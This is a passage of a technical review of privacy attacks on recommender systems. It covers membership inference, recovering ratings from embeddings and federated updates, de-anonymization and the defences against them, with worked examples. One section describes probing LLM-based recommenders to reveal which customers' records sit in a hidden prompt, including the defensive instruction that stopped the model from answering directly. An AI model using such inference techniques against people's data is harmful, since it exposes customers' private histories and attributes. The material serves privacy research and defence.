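An attack using a neural shadow model works almost perfectly against a neural target but no better than guessing against the other two targets. Attackers choose the shadow model's design but usually don't know the target's, so they can't tell which result to expect. The attack was more robust on MovieLens, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.998. When the shadow and target models differed in data as well as design, one attack on the music recommender reached an AUC of only 0.608.

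The attack also works less well when the recommendation list is shorter. Against the item-based recommender on MovieLens, cutting the list from 100 items to 20 reduced the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764. An attacker who sees only one screen of recommendations would therefore do much worse than in the headline results.

### Who counts as a non-member

In these experiments, members received personalised recommendations and non-members received the most popular items. Zhang and colleagues reason that the recommender has no data about non-members, so it can't personalise their lists. This makes the attack much easier, because all non-members get nearly the same list.

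Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that draws each non-member's recommendations at random from a larger pool of popular items and leaves members' lists unchanged. Random popular items should still resemble a person's history less than personalised ones do, so an attack that detected personalisation should still have worked. Instead, the AUC against matrix factorization fell to between 0.50 and 0.51 on all three datasets. Against the neural recommender on Amazon Digital Music, it fell from 0.987 to 0.576. The AUC fell less against item-based filtering on the same data, from 0.926 to 0.812. In most cases, then, the attack seems to have been detecting the standard list of popular items given to non-members.

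That list reveals whether a service has a history for someone, which is different from whether it trained on that history. Many recommenders can personalise the list of a customer who opted out of training or joined after it finished. In their survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the popular-items assumption "brittle" for this reason. They also note that two people with similar tastes may get similar recommendations even if the recommender trained on only one of them.

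A stricter test would use the same algorithm for everyone. The attacker would then have to rely on overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training data more closely than new data. The AUCs above don't show how well the attack would do in that test.

### Correcting for a poor shadow model

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Learning for Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, try to make the attack work when the shadow model imitates the target poorly. They identify two sources of error: the shadow model's gaps differ from the target's, and the attacker's item embeddings differ from those inside the target.

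To reduce the first error, the attacker uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into probability distributions. The autoencoder splits each z into two parts, one meant to hold what the shadow and target have in common and the other what is peculiar to each. It is trained on both recommenders' gaps, which doesn't require knowing who the target's members are. The attacker therefore needs histories and recommendations for many of the target's users, even to test only one.

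For the second error, the method gives each example a score:

score = (classifier's loss on the true z) / (classifier's loss on the estimated z)

If the losses are 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.25, which indicates that the estimate is unreliable. The attacker can't observe the true z or the target's membership labels, so the method uses its own latest estimates instead. It alternates between improving the scores and retraining the rest of the attack.

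With a matrix factorization shadow model trained on MovieLens and an item-based target trained on Amazon Digital Music, the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.980. The AUC exceeded 0.8 in more than 80% of the settings tested. Nearly all the improvement seems to come from the scores. In four tests on recommenders that ignore the order of a person's choices, the original attack had AUCs of 0.51–0.53. Adding the autoencoder raised them to 0.52–0.55, and adding the scores raised them to at least 0.99.

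The attacker doesn't need outside ratings. Wang and colleagues also built item embeddings from item descriptions with a small version of BERT, and the attack still reached AUCs of 0.77–0.98. But they kept the assumption that non-members receive popular items.

A later comparison, in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to the debiasing attack. It used shadow models that differed from the target in both design and data. On Amazon Beauty, the attack's accuracy was at most 57% in nine of ten tests. Against a neural recommender on MovieLens, the attack classified everyone as a member. It did much better against some other recommenders, reaching 98% accuracy in one case.

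Part of the disagreement may come from the metrics. AUC measures only how well an attack ranks people, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off. An attack that ranks members above non-members but gives everyone a high score can have an excellent AUC and an accuracy of 50%. An attacker without examples of the target's members would have trouble correcting the cut-off.

### Attacks without a shadow model

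Chi and colleagues' own attack replaces the shadow model with an empty account. The attacker registers as a new user, records the recommendations and treats them as the service's popular items. With p as the average embedding of those items, it calculates two distances:

α₁ = |p − t| and α₂ = |h − t|

If α₁ is larger than α₂, the person's recommendations are closer to their history than to the popular items, and the attack classifies them as a member. For Priya, α₁ is the distance from (1, 1) to (1.6, 0.2), which is 1.0, and α₂ is 0.3, so the attack classifies her as a member.

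The table shows the share of members the attack found. The last three recommenders are sequential, meaning they use the order of a person's choices to predict the next one. Ta-Feng is a record of supermarket purchases in Taiwan.

| Target recommender | MovieLens 1M (false-positive rate) | Amazon Beauty | Ta-Feng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 61.1% (2.5%) | 63.0% | 96.1% |
| Neural | 96.0% (2.5%) | 24.1% | 71.3% |
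| BERT4Rec | 67.5% (5.9%) | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Caser | 99.7% (2.5%) | 45.3% | 95.4% |
| GRU4Rec | 99.9% (3.3%) | 84.5% | 98.3% |

On Amazon Beauty and Ta-Feng, the attack classified no non-members as members. This result is less impressive given the lists the non-members saw. If a non-member gets the same list as the empty account, then t equals p and α₁ is zero, so the attack can't classify that person as a member. The few false positives on MovieLens presumably had lists that differed slightly from the empty account's.

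The attack is also fast, taking 3.7 seconds on average, compared with about two minutes for Zhang and colleagues' attack and 2.7 hours for the debiasing attack. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on the service showing popular items to new users.

Hybrid recommenders break that assumption because they use attributes as well as behaviour. A new user who states an age, gender and occupation gets personalised recommendations straight away. In December 2025, Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, adapted the attack to such systems. The attacker queries the recommender twice, once with the target's history and attributes and once with the attributes alone. The second list serves as the reference, and its average embedding is r. The score is a ratio:

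ρ = |t − h| / |t − r|

A ratio below 1 means the full recommendations are closer to the person's history than to the reference, so the attack classifies the person as a member. If the reference for someone with Priya's attributes averages (1.2, 0.5), then |t − r| is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so she is again classified as a member. The attacker has to know her attributes for this attack, but tries to infer them in the attacks earlier in the report.

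Chi and colleagues tested the attack on two hybrid recommenders, DropoutNet and Heater. The last column gives the result for Zhang and colleagues' attack with a mismatched shadow model.

| Target and dataset | Accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | Zhang and colleagues' attack, same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DropoutNet, MovieLens 1M | 93.4% | 99.8% | 24.6% |
| DropoutNet, MovieLens 100K | 91.0% | 68.9% | 21.3% |
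| Heater, MovieLens 1M | 83.8% | 97.8% | 25.1% |
| Heater, MovieLens 100K | 75.2% | 56.1% | 3.2% |

The fixed cut-off of 1 isn't always a good choice. For Heater on MovieLens 1M, a cut-off that allows 1% false positives identifies 97.8% of members, so its accuracy is at least 97.8%, compared with 83.8% for a cut-off of 1. To find the better cut-off, an attacker would need to already know whether some people were members.

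Chi and colleagues criticise the earlier experiments for treating every non-member as a newcomer without a history. Their own experiment may partly share this problem. The main text doesn't explain how the recommender turned a non-member's history into the preference embedding it takes as input. If the recommender made little use of that history, the attack would again detect whether the recommender had a usable history for a person, and the results would overstate how well the attack detects whether that person was in the training data.

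### Recommenders built on language models

A recommender built on a large language model can hold personal data in its prompt as well as in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose hidden prompt contains one to ten examples, each with a customer's history and the items recommended to that customer. Here a member is someone whose record is in the prompt. Even if the model never trained on that record, its presence in the prompt shows that the person is a customer.

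In the simplest attack, the attacker asks the model whether it has seen a user with a given history. This worked surprisingly well until the researchers instructed the model not to answer such questions. They therefore designed two attacks that look like ordinary requests for recommendations.

ItemMem assumes that the attacker knows the person's history and some earlier recommendations to that person. The attacker submits the history and counts how many of the earlier recommendations come back. The best cut-offs were between six and ten repeated items. RecInertia replaces part of the history with dissimilar items and measures how much the recommendations change. A model with the original record in its prompt tends to keep producing the original recommendations. Replacing more items weakened this attack, perhaps because the new history then influenced the model more than the original record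 did.

He and colleagues tested open models including Mistral, Llama 4 and GPT-OSS on MovieLens and two Amazon datasets. Both attacks worked well, and the newer models appeared more vulnerable. An adaptation of Zhang and colleagues' attack, which compared the text of the history with that of the recommendations, failed. This makes sense because a language model can personalise its answer to any history in a request, whether or not the prompt also contains that history. Telling the model to vary its recommendations and using a second model to check the output for signs of copying reduced the leak in some cases but didn't stop it.

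MovieLens may also have been in the language models' original training data, which could have distorted the results. To test this, three models were given all but the last film in a user's history and asked for the missing one. They named it for only 0.03–0.22% of users, and for none in the Amazon data, so the leak more likely came from the prompt.

Each test compared one person in the prompt with one outside it, but in practice, a prompt with ten examples drawn at random from 10,000 customers would contain any particular customer only 0.1% of the time. The attacker's odds improve if the service picks examples that resemble the current request, because a request that copies a customer's history may cause the service to retrieve that customer's record.

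In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead infer whether data was used in training. Shadow models imitate such large systems poorly, so the researchers use distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. They treat member and non-member data differently during distillation to make the two easier to distinguish. A classifier then combines the resulting model's confidence, entropy, loss and hidden-layer values. In tests with T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA 3, this method outperformed attacks that used shadow models or only one of these signals. He and colleagues caution in their survey that the method depends on suitable auxiliary data.

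### How much a positive result proves

Most experiments use similar numbers of members and non-members, but an attacker may search a population in which members are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people are members, and an attack finds 60% of members with a false-positive rate of 10%. It correctly flags 60 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 60 of the 1,050 people it flags, or 5.7%, are members.

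This share depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The table applies two published results to the same population, along with a hypothetical attack with a much lower false-positive rate.

| Attack | Members found | False-positive rate | Share of flagged people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60% | 10% | 5.7% |
| Shadow-free, item-based target, MovieLens 1M | 61.1% | 2.5% | 20% |
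| Reference recommendation, DropoutNet, MovieLens 100K | 68.9% | 1% | 41% |
| Hypothetical | 60% | 0.1% | 86% |

The attacker's prior suspicion matters just as much, so a weak attack that is nearly useless for searching a city can be quite informative about one suspect. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is six in the first row. For a random person, the odds rise from 1:99 to 6:99. For someone who already thinks there is a 50% chance that their spouse uses a dating site, the odds rise from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%.

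The two earliest studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, report only AUC, which isn't enough to calculate the share of members found at a given false-positive rate. If members' and non-members' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.8 corresponds to finding about 13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but real scores may be distributed quite differently.

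Chi and colleagues' 2024 paper gives true- and false-positive rates at a single cut-off, and their 2025 paper fixes the false-positive rate at 1%. He and colleagues plot results at low false-positive rates for the attacks on prompts, but with 100 non-members, a 1% rate is one person. MovieLens 100K has only 943 users, so a 1% rate there is at most nine people. None of these papers reports a result at 0.1%, the rate in the last row of the table.

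The survey by He and colleagues describes one method, RecLiRA, as strong at low false-positive rates. RecLiRA trains shadow models with and without a given record and compares the target model's confidence with each group's. It can test either a whole user or a single rating, but it needs the target model's scores, which recommendation lists don't reveal.

### Attackers who hold embeddings

In all four attacks on conventional recommenders, the attacker uses recommendation lists and item embeddings it computed itself, without access to the target's user embeddings. The survey explains the focus on outside attackers by noting that access to a model's parameters is "exceedingly rare" in practice. Most of the exceptions it lists are attacks on federated recommenders or companies' tests of their own systems.

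A curious partner sees more than these outsiders. If it receives both user and item embeddings from a matrix factorization model, it can multiply them to get the predicted scores that RecLiRA needs. The partner might therefore do better than the published attacks, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

If the file has no names, the partner could also look for a particular person's embedding. Suppose it knows that Joan gave the thriller 4 stars and the romance 1, and it has both films' embeddings, (2, 0) and (0, 2). Only the user embedding (2, 0.5) predicts both ratings exactly, so the partner can check the file for that row. In a large file, other people might have almost the same two numbers, but a coincidence is less likely with longer embeddings and more known ratings.

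A match would suggest that Joan is a customer, which is sensitive if the source company is a clinic. It wouldn't prove that the company trained on her ratings, because a company can calculate a new customer's embedding in the same way after training. Someone checking whether a company respected an opt-out would need further evidence.

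## Recovering ratings from embeddings and model updates

A partner that has both Joan's user embedding and the item embeddings can try to work out which films she rated. He and colleagues point out that this can reveal more than user-level membership, since a particular purchase may be far more sensitive than the fact that someone uses a shop. Individual ratings are also harder to infer than user-level membership, because the attacker has to separate the effect of one rating from those of the person's other ratings.

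The product of Joan's embedding and a film's embedding predicts how many stars she would give the film, not whether she has rated it. Her products are 4 for the thriller, 2.5 for the comedy and 1 for the romance. She rated the thriller and the romance, so an attacker who picked the two films with the highest products would get one wrong. In a system trained on clicks, a high product is better evidence that a person has used an item, because training raises the scores of used items. But a recommender also has to give high scores to some items the person hasn't used, so that it can recommend them.

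Different histories can also produce the same embedding. Marta's embedding is (2, 1), and she rated all three films. With λ at zero, any two of her ratings would have given her exactly the same embedding, so an attacker can't tell from it whether she rated the comedy.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack against Recommender Systems with Long-tailed Distribution*, note that existing attacks struggle with items that few people have rated, because there is so little information about them. They designed an attack called MINER to do better. An improvement would matter because an obscure film or a specialist medical product usually reveals more about a person than a bestseller does.

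### Watching recommendations change

An attacker can also infer individual choices from changes in public recommendations, without seeing any embeddings. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) demonstrated this with the lists of related items that many shops display. The attacker starts with some items the target is known to have chosen, perhaps from public reviews, and monitors the list attached to each. Suppose Joan has reviewed six obscure novels. If the same book about divorce climbs the lists of five of them in one week, she has probably just bought it. Thousands of customers influence the lists, but very few have read the same six novels.

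Calandrino and colleagues tested the attack on several real sites. Hunch, a recommendation site that asked its users questions, published the correlations between all its items. With settings that favoured accuracy, the attack inferred a third of the test users' secret answers without error. On LibraryThing, where people catalogue their books, it could make 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy or six at 90%. In a simulation with Netflix ratings, it inferred 4.5% of the transactions of sufficiently active users with 90% accuracy. It worked best on unusual choices and less popular items, which are the hardest for a recommender to predict. A partner that received updated item embeddings every week could look for similar changes.

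This attack only detects choices made after the attacker starts watching. To infer earlier ones, Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, add fake users to the recommender. The attacker picks a sensitive item, such as a hospital in an app that recommends places, and some harmless decoys that the system rarely recommends. The fake users' ratings link the decoys to the hospital. When the recommender next retrains, it starts to recommend the decoys to people who have visited the hospital. The attacker then only has to see a decoy among someone's recommendations, which that person may share because the decoy looks innocent.

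At best, the attack on Foursquare flagged only users who had made the sensitive visit, and it found half of all such users. On MovieLens, precision was at most 74.6% and recall 23.5%. Some false alarms probably occur because a user who would like the sensitive film but hasn't rated it has a similar embedding to those who have, so the decoys suit that user too. The attacker needs the item embeddings or an estimate of them, but not the ratings. A curious partner often has the item embeddings already, but it would have to break the agreed procedure to create the fake accounts.

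*On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* describes an attack that involves no tampering. Xin, Yang and colleagues train a neural network to predict a user's past clicks from the items the system currently shows that user, and report a serious leak on two real datasets. They worry about logs of recommendations, which companies often guard less carefully than logs of clicks and may share between departments. Replacing some recommendations with random or popular items reduces the leak but makes the recommendations worse.

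### How a few ratings identify a person

Recovered ratings can also identify the person who gave them. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings from 480,189 subscribers, with names removed, for a competition to improve its recommender. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could usually find that subscriber's record and see the other ratings in it.

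Their method compares the known ratings with every record and adds up the matches in stars and dates. Each film's weight is 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it), so a match on a film with 100 raters counts 2.5 times as much as a match on one with 100,000. The method accepts the best record only if its score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations. This lets it detect when the target isn't in the data, which was important because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers.

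Narayanan and Shmatikov found that eight ratings and their dates were enough to uniquely identify 99% of Netflix subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of subscribers, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. The researchers also matched public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to Netflix records and uncovered the reviewers' apparent political preferences.

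So few ratings are enough because the table is nearly empty and people's histories overlap very little. Suppose no other subscriber's record agrees with more than a tenth of Joan's ratings. The chance that a given record agrees with eight of her ratings picked at random is then at most 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Across 480,000 subscribers, the expected number of wrong records that match is at most about 0.005. Each extra rating divides this limit by ten, so an attacker can tolerate some errors by learning a few more ratings.

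An embedding contains no dates, so these figures don't apply directly to ratings inferred from one. The server of a federated recommender is better placed to identify users, because it knows when each model update arrived. If it can recover ratings from the updates, removing device names gives little protection to anyone who also posts reviews in public. The harm may also last. Narayanan and Shmatikov observe that people whose histories have become public can't safely start again under a new name, since any films they mention under it could link them to the old record.

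### What a model update gives away

A federated recommender trains in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current item embeddings to selected devices, and each device sends back a gradient for each item, which the server uses to adjust that item's embedding.

When the loss for a rating is the squared error (r − p·q)², the gradient for the item embedding is

g = −2(r − p·q) p = −2e p

where e is the prediction error. An item the user hasn't rated has no error term, so its gradient is zero. The non-zero rows of the update therefore list the items the user rated, except for any the model already predicts perfectly. Each of these rows is also the user embedding multiplied by a number, so they all lie along the same line, which gives the direction of the embedding.

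The usual penalty on large embeddings adds a multiple of the item embedding q to the gradient, but this doesn't protect the user. *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Masks* (2021) explains that the server knows q and the training rule, so it can subtract the extra term. The only unknowns are the user's embeddings and ratings.

For example, suppose a user with embedding (1, 2) gives 4 stars to an item with embedding (0.5, 0.5). The prediction is 1.5 and the error 2.5, so the device sends (−5, −10). The server can tell that the user embedding is c(1, 2) for some number c. To produce that gradient the error must be 2.5/c, and the prediction is 1.5c, so the rating is

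r = 2.5/c + 1.5c

For positive c, this is at least 3.87, and a negative c would make the rating negative, so the rating must be 4 or 5 on a five-star scale.

The same user gives 3 stars to a second item, with embedding (1, 0). The prediction is 1 and the error 2, so the device sends (−4, −8). By the same reasoning, this rating must be 2/c + c. Four values of c make the first rating a whole number, but only one of them does the same for the second:

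| c | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 5 | 3.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.67 | 4 | 2.87 |
| 2.72 | 5 | 3.46 |

The server has recovered both ratings and the exact user embedding from one update.

It doesn't even need to know that ratings are whole numbers if it sees two updates in a row. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, derived this result. Between the updates, the device adjusts its user embedding by a rule the server knows. In the example, suppose it adds 0.1 times the error times the item embedding for each rated item. The new user embedding is then

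c(1, 2) + (0.325, 0.125)/c

The device keeps the embedding private, but the server can work out its direction from the rows of the next update. The true embedding is now (1.325, 2.125), so the server learns that the second number is 1.60 times the first. The only positive c that gives this ratio is 1, so the server again recovers everything.

The derivation assumes that the server can tell which updates came from the same device and that the device takes one training step per round. If it takes several steps, the item embeddings change on the device between steps, and the rows no longer lie exactly along one line.

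### Hiding rated items among others

Chai and colleagues respond by encrypting the gradients in a way that still lets the server add them up. If a device encrypts and sends only the rows for items its user has rated, the server can't read the numbers but can still see which items they belong to. Sending an encrypted row for every item avoids this but is slow. With 610 users and 2,560 films, a round took 5,786 seconds this way, compared with 335 seconds when devices sent only the rated rows. As a compromise, Chai and colleagues suggest that each device also send rows for some "dummy items" that the user hasn't rated.

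If the rows aren't encrypted, dummy rows have to resemble genuine ones. Genuine rows are all multiples of the user's embedding, so a row of random numbers would stand out. A device can instead invent a plausible rating for the item and calculate its gradient as usual, although invented ratings slightly distort what the recommender learns.

The device should also keep the same dummies from round to round. Suppose a user has rated 20 of MovieLens's 3,706 films and the device adds 80 dummies. If it draws new dummies each round, all 20 rated films will reappear in the second round, but on average fewer than two of the first 80 dummies will. After three rounds, the server could recover the list of rated films almost perfectly by keeping only the films that appeared every time.

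Systems trained on clicks already have something like dummy items. Their data contain no dislikes, so each device also trains on a sample of unused items, typically with a target of 1 for used items and 0 for sampled ones. *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a curious server can tell the used items from the sampled ones.

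For matrix factorization with a single training step, the used items are easy to identify from the model update. As long as predictions lie between 0 and 1, the error is positive for used items and negative for unused ones, so the gradients for the two groups point in opposite directions. If the device samples four unused items for every used one, the smaller group contains the used items.

Neural recommenders are harder to attack because the layers above the embeddings also affect the gradients. The server in Yuan and colleagues' attack handles this by trial and error. It sees which items a device has updated, randomly labels about a fifth of them as used, and trains a shadow model on those labels. If a label is right, the item's embedding in the shadow model should end up close to the one the device uploaded. The server keeps the labels of the closest items, guesses the rest again, and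 repeats. In a preliminary test where the server knew every label but one, a similar comparison inferred the missing label correctly 80–99.9% of the time.

The table gives the F1 scores of the full attack, in which the server knows none of the labels. Because the attack selects roughly as many items as the person has used, F1 is close to the share of selected items that are correct.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Neural recommender | Graph-based recommender |
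|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Steam video games | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Amazon phones and accessories | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

On MovieLens, people with short histories were more exposed than those with long ones. Knowing which items were popular also helped the server in most cases. The server guessed from only one round's upload. Since devices sample a new set of unused items each time they take part, the server could probably do better by looking for items that recur across rounds.

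These results may seem to conflict with *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024), which tested nine attacks, most of which try to reconstruct private images from updates. Many worked on the gradient of a single example, but they did poorly when each device trained on batches and took many steps before uploading. The attack that did best required the server to insert extra layers that made the model much worse.

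But in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, devices also trained for 20 passes over their data before each upload, and the attack still did much better than chance. One likely reason is that the attack needs only a yes or no for each item, while a recognisable image requires thousands of pixel values. Each item also has its own embedding, so the server knows which values to check. Zhu and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to doubt that the exact algebra above still works after long local training, but the server may still be able to infer which items a user has used.

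Yuan and colleagues also propose a defence. Each device adds a term to its loss that penalises moving the item embeddings away from the values the server sent, so that more of the learning happens in the private user embedding. They designed it because local differential privacy, in which devices add noise to their updates, usually stopped the attack only by making recommendations considerably worse.

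The penalty works very well in some cases. For the neural recommender on MovieLens, it cut the attack's F1 from 0.59 to 0.21, the same as random guessing, while the hit rate at 10 rose slightly from 36.9% to 37.4%. For the graph-based recommender on Steam, lowering the F1 to 0.22 also lowered the hit rate from 69.4% to 54.7%. For the neural recommender on Amazon, the F1 never fell below 0.31, although Yuan and colleagues write that the defence reduces the attack to random guessing in all cases. Making an update smaller may not hide its pattern, since the server receives exact numbers. A stricter test would let the server train its shadow models with the same penalty.

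A server that interferes with training could learn even more. *RAIFLE* describes an attack in which the server manipulates the features of the items it shows to users, so that their responses are easier to infer from the updates. Checking that the server has added up the updates correctly would not expose the attack, because the manipulation happens before the device starts training.

### Inferring attributes from updates

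A server that can't recover someone's ratings may still be able to infer their gender or age. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Yuan and Yin, 2022) adapts the classifier attack on user embeddings to model updates. The server compares the model before and after a device trains it, combines all the changes into one vector, and trains a small neural network on labelled users to predict the attribute from this vector.

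With a tenth of the users labelled, the attack had an F1 of 0.68 for gender and about 0.52 for age, which was split into three groups, on both MovieLens 100K and MovieLens 1M. Zhang and colleagues compare this with random guessing, not with always guessing the most common group. On MovieLens 1M, always guessing "man" would score 0.72 if they pooled the answers, which is better than the attack. If they averaged F1 over the two genders, it would score only 0.42, and the attack extracts a good deal of information.

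Zhang and colleagues then attacked each part of the model separately. The part that computes the user embedding leaked the most. The layers that combine user and item embeddings leaked less, and the first of them leaked more than the last. Attacking the other layers along with the first hardly helped, probably because the layers contain much of the same information.

The ranking of the item embeddings is less clear. One formula in the paper treats them as more revealing than the combining layers, but the settings for the final defence give them the least noise, as if they were the least revealing. Because the defence adds more noise to the parts that leak more, a mistake in this ranking would give some parts too much noise or too little.

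The user part unsurprisingly leaks a lot, because each device feeds the person's own gender, age and occupation into it. The design represents gender as two inputs, (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with its own column of weights. An input of 0 contributes nothing to the prediction, so training leaves its column unchanged. In the undefended system, a server should therefore be able to tell a person's gender by comparing the model it sent with the one it got back and seeing which column changed. Zhang and colleagues' classifier has to find this pattern among thousands of other numbers, so its F1 may greatly understate the leak.

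For the same reason, the result doesn't show how much a recommender trained only on ratings would leak. The closest comparison is the item embeddings, whose gradients in plain matrix factorization reveal the direction of the user embedding. A server could run the ordinary attribute attack on that direction. Zhang and colleagues tested a federated matrix factorization model trained with some noise. The attack did slightly better against this model than against the undefended graph-based one, with an F1 of about 0.7 for gender.

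When companies rather than individual devices train a model jointly, each upload already combines data from many customers. The similarity attack that Guo and colleagues simulated in this setting is a weak test of privacy. Two films can have similar embeddings just because their descriptions are alike, so the similarity may reveal nothing about any customer. A server also sees how the embeddings change over the rounds, and the attacks by Chai and colleagues and by Calandrino and colleagues both depend on changes. Because the similarity attack ignores these changes, resisting it is only limited evidence of privacy.

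### Adding the updates together

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the devices' updates without seeing any single one. In the usual design, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three phones want to send −5, 3 and 1. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on 12, and the second and third on 7:

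| Phone | True update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | −5 | −5 + 40 + 12 = 47 |
| Second | 3 | 3 − 40 + 7 = −30 |
| Third | 1 | 1 − 12 − 7 = −18 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the server gets the right total. Real protocols use very large random numbers and must handle phones that disconnect partway through a round.

This blocks the attacks above in their basic form, because they all start from one device's update. The server can see that somebody in the round rated a certain film, but not who. For a popular film, the row in the total mixes many people's embeddings, so it doesn't give the direction of any one person's embedding.

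The protection is weaker for films that few users have rated. If only one participant in a round has rated a film, that film's row in the total is that person's gradient. If 20 of MovieLens's 6,040 users have rated a film and 100 random users take part in each round, a non-zero row for that film has about an 84% chance of coming from only one person.

In plain matrix factorization with one training step, two such rows that lie along the same line probably belong to the same user. The server could therefore link several obscure films to one unnamed person, and obscure films are the most useful for finding that person's public reviews. Dummy items would make this harder, because other participants would often choose the same films as dummies, and their rows would mix with the genuine ones.

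Given enough rounds, a server may also be able to undo the addition. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, write the totals as

G_total = P × G_individual

Each row of G_individual is one user's update. P has a row for each round and a column for each user, with a 1 if the user took part and a 0 otherwise. If the server knows P, it only has to solve a set of linear equations to find G_individual. For example, suppose the three phones send the same updates as before, but only two phones take part in each round. The first and second updates add up to −2, the second and third to 4, and the first and third to −4. Adding the first and last totals, subtracting the middle one and halving the result gives (−2 − 4 − 4)/2 = −5, which is the first phone's update.

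Secure aggregation alone doesn't give the server the entries of P. But operators of federated systems often collect diagnostics, such as how many times each phone has trained, to avoid draining batteries. Lam and colleagues show that such counts can be enough to recover P. If a phone trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10, most patterns of participation are impossible. An optimisation program searches the remaining patterns for one consistent with the totals. If the diagnostics record the exact time of each training session, the server can skip the search.

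Lam and colleagues report separating individual users' updates from the totals with up to thousands of participants. Standard attacks on the separated updates recovered private data that they often couldn't recover from the totals. The experiments on the method's limits used artificial updates, with a tenth of the users taking part in each round and a participation count for every ten rounds.

The attack also needs a server that does more than inspect the updates it receives. In the basic attack, the server repeatedly sends out the same model so that each device returns the same update every time. Lam and colleagues extend the method to updates that vary between rounds, treating the variation as noise and recovering each user's average update.

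The number of rounds is a bigger obstacle in large systems. To separate every user's update by solving these equations, the server needs at least as many rounds as there are users. Yuan and colleagues' Amazon recommender had 13,174 users and trained for at most 200 rounds, so its server would need thousands more rounds. With twenty companies training together, the server could separate their updates in a few dozen rounds, provided they didn't all take part every time. If they did, every column of P would be the same and the server could recover only the sum of their updates.

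## Training a recommender to hide chosen attributes

A company that shares finished user embeddings with a partner can try to train them to predict ratings well but gender poorly. Secure aggregation hides individual updates during training, but it doesn't protect the finished embeddings once they are shared. The usual method is adversarial training, which means training against a simulated attacker. PrivNet applies it to the values that pass between two companies, while Resheff and colleagues apply it to the recommender's own user embeddings.

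### Gradient reversal

Resheff and colleagues attach a small classifier to the user embeddings for each attribute they want to hide. The classifier learns to predict the attribute, and the embeddings change to make it fail. In each training step, a user's embedding p changes to

p − α [ ∂L_rec/∂p − λ Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂p ]

L_rec is the recommender's loss, Lᵢ is the loss of the classifier for attribute i, and α is the step size. As in PrivNet, λ weights the defence. Each gradient points in the direction that increases its loss fastest, so the step lowers the recommender's loss and, because the two minus signs cancel, raises the classifiers' losses. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a negative λ would train the embeddings to reveal the attributes.

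A gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the attribute classifier lets both train together. The layer passes the embedding on unchanged but multiplies the gradient that comes back by −λ. The classifier's weights receive the ordinary gradient, so the classifier keeps learning to predict the attribute while the embeddings are trained to make it harder to predict. *FedAU2* (2025) uses the same layer in federated recommenders.

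For example, the gender classifier from the invented film service has weights (1.2, −0.8) and gives Marta, whose embedding is (2, 1), a 75% probability of being a woman. Marta is a woman, so the classifier gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.25, and the gradient of its loss is −0.25 × (1.2, −0.8) = (−0.3, 0.2). With α at 0.5 and λ at 1, the reversed gradient moves her embedding to (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−0.3, 0.2) = (1.85, 1.1), and the probability falls to 70%.

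Before this step, Marta's predicted ratings were exactly right. Now the model predicts 3.7 instead of 4 for the thriller and 2.2 instead of 2 for the romance. The recommender's loss will move her embedding part of the way back, so training has to balance accurate ratings against hiding gender. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) warns that removing every trace of an attribute can also destroy legitimate information about preferences. Here, a preference for thrillers over romances reveals gender, but the recommender also needs it to predict ratings.

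The company can calculate this step for Marta because she stated her gender, but not for Joan, who didn't. In matrix factorization each user has a separate embedding, so changing Marta's doesn't directly change Joan's. Resheff and colleagues acknowledge that their method only hides attributes known during training. MovieLens records everyone's gender and age, so their experiment doesn't show how well the method protects people like Joan.

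### A setting that works and one that backfires

Resheff and colleagues hid gender and age together. The table shows how accurately a classifier could still predict each attribute, along with the hit rate at 10.

| Numbers per embedding | λ | Gender | Age | Hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 77.0% | 41.3% | 3.05% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 2.88% |
| 10 | 1 | 71.7% | 34.5% | 2.43% |
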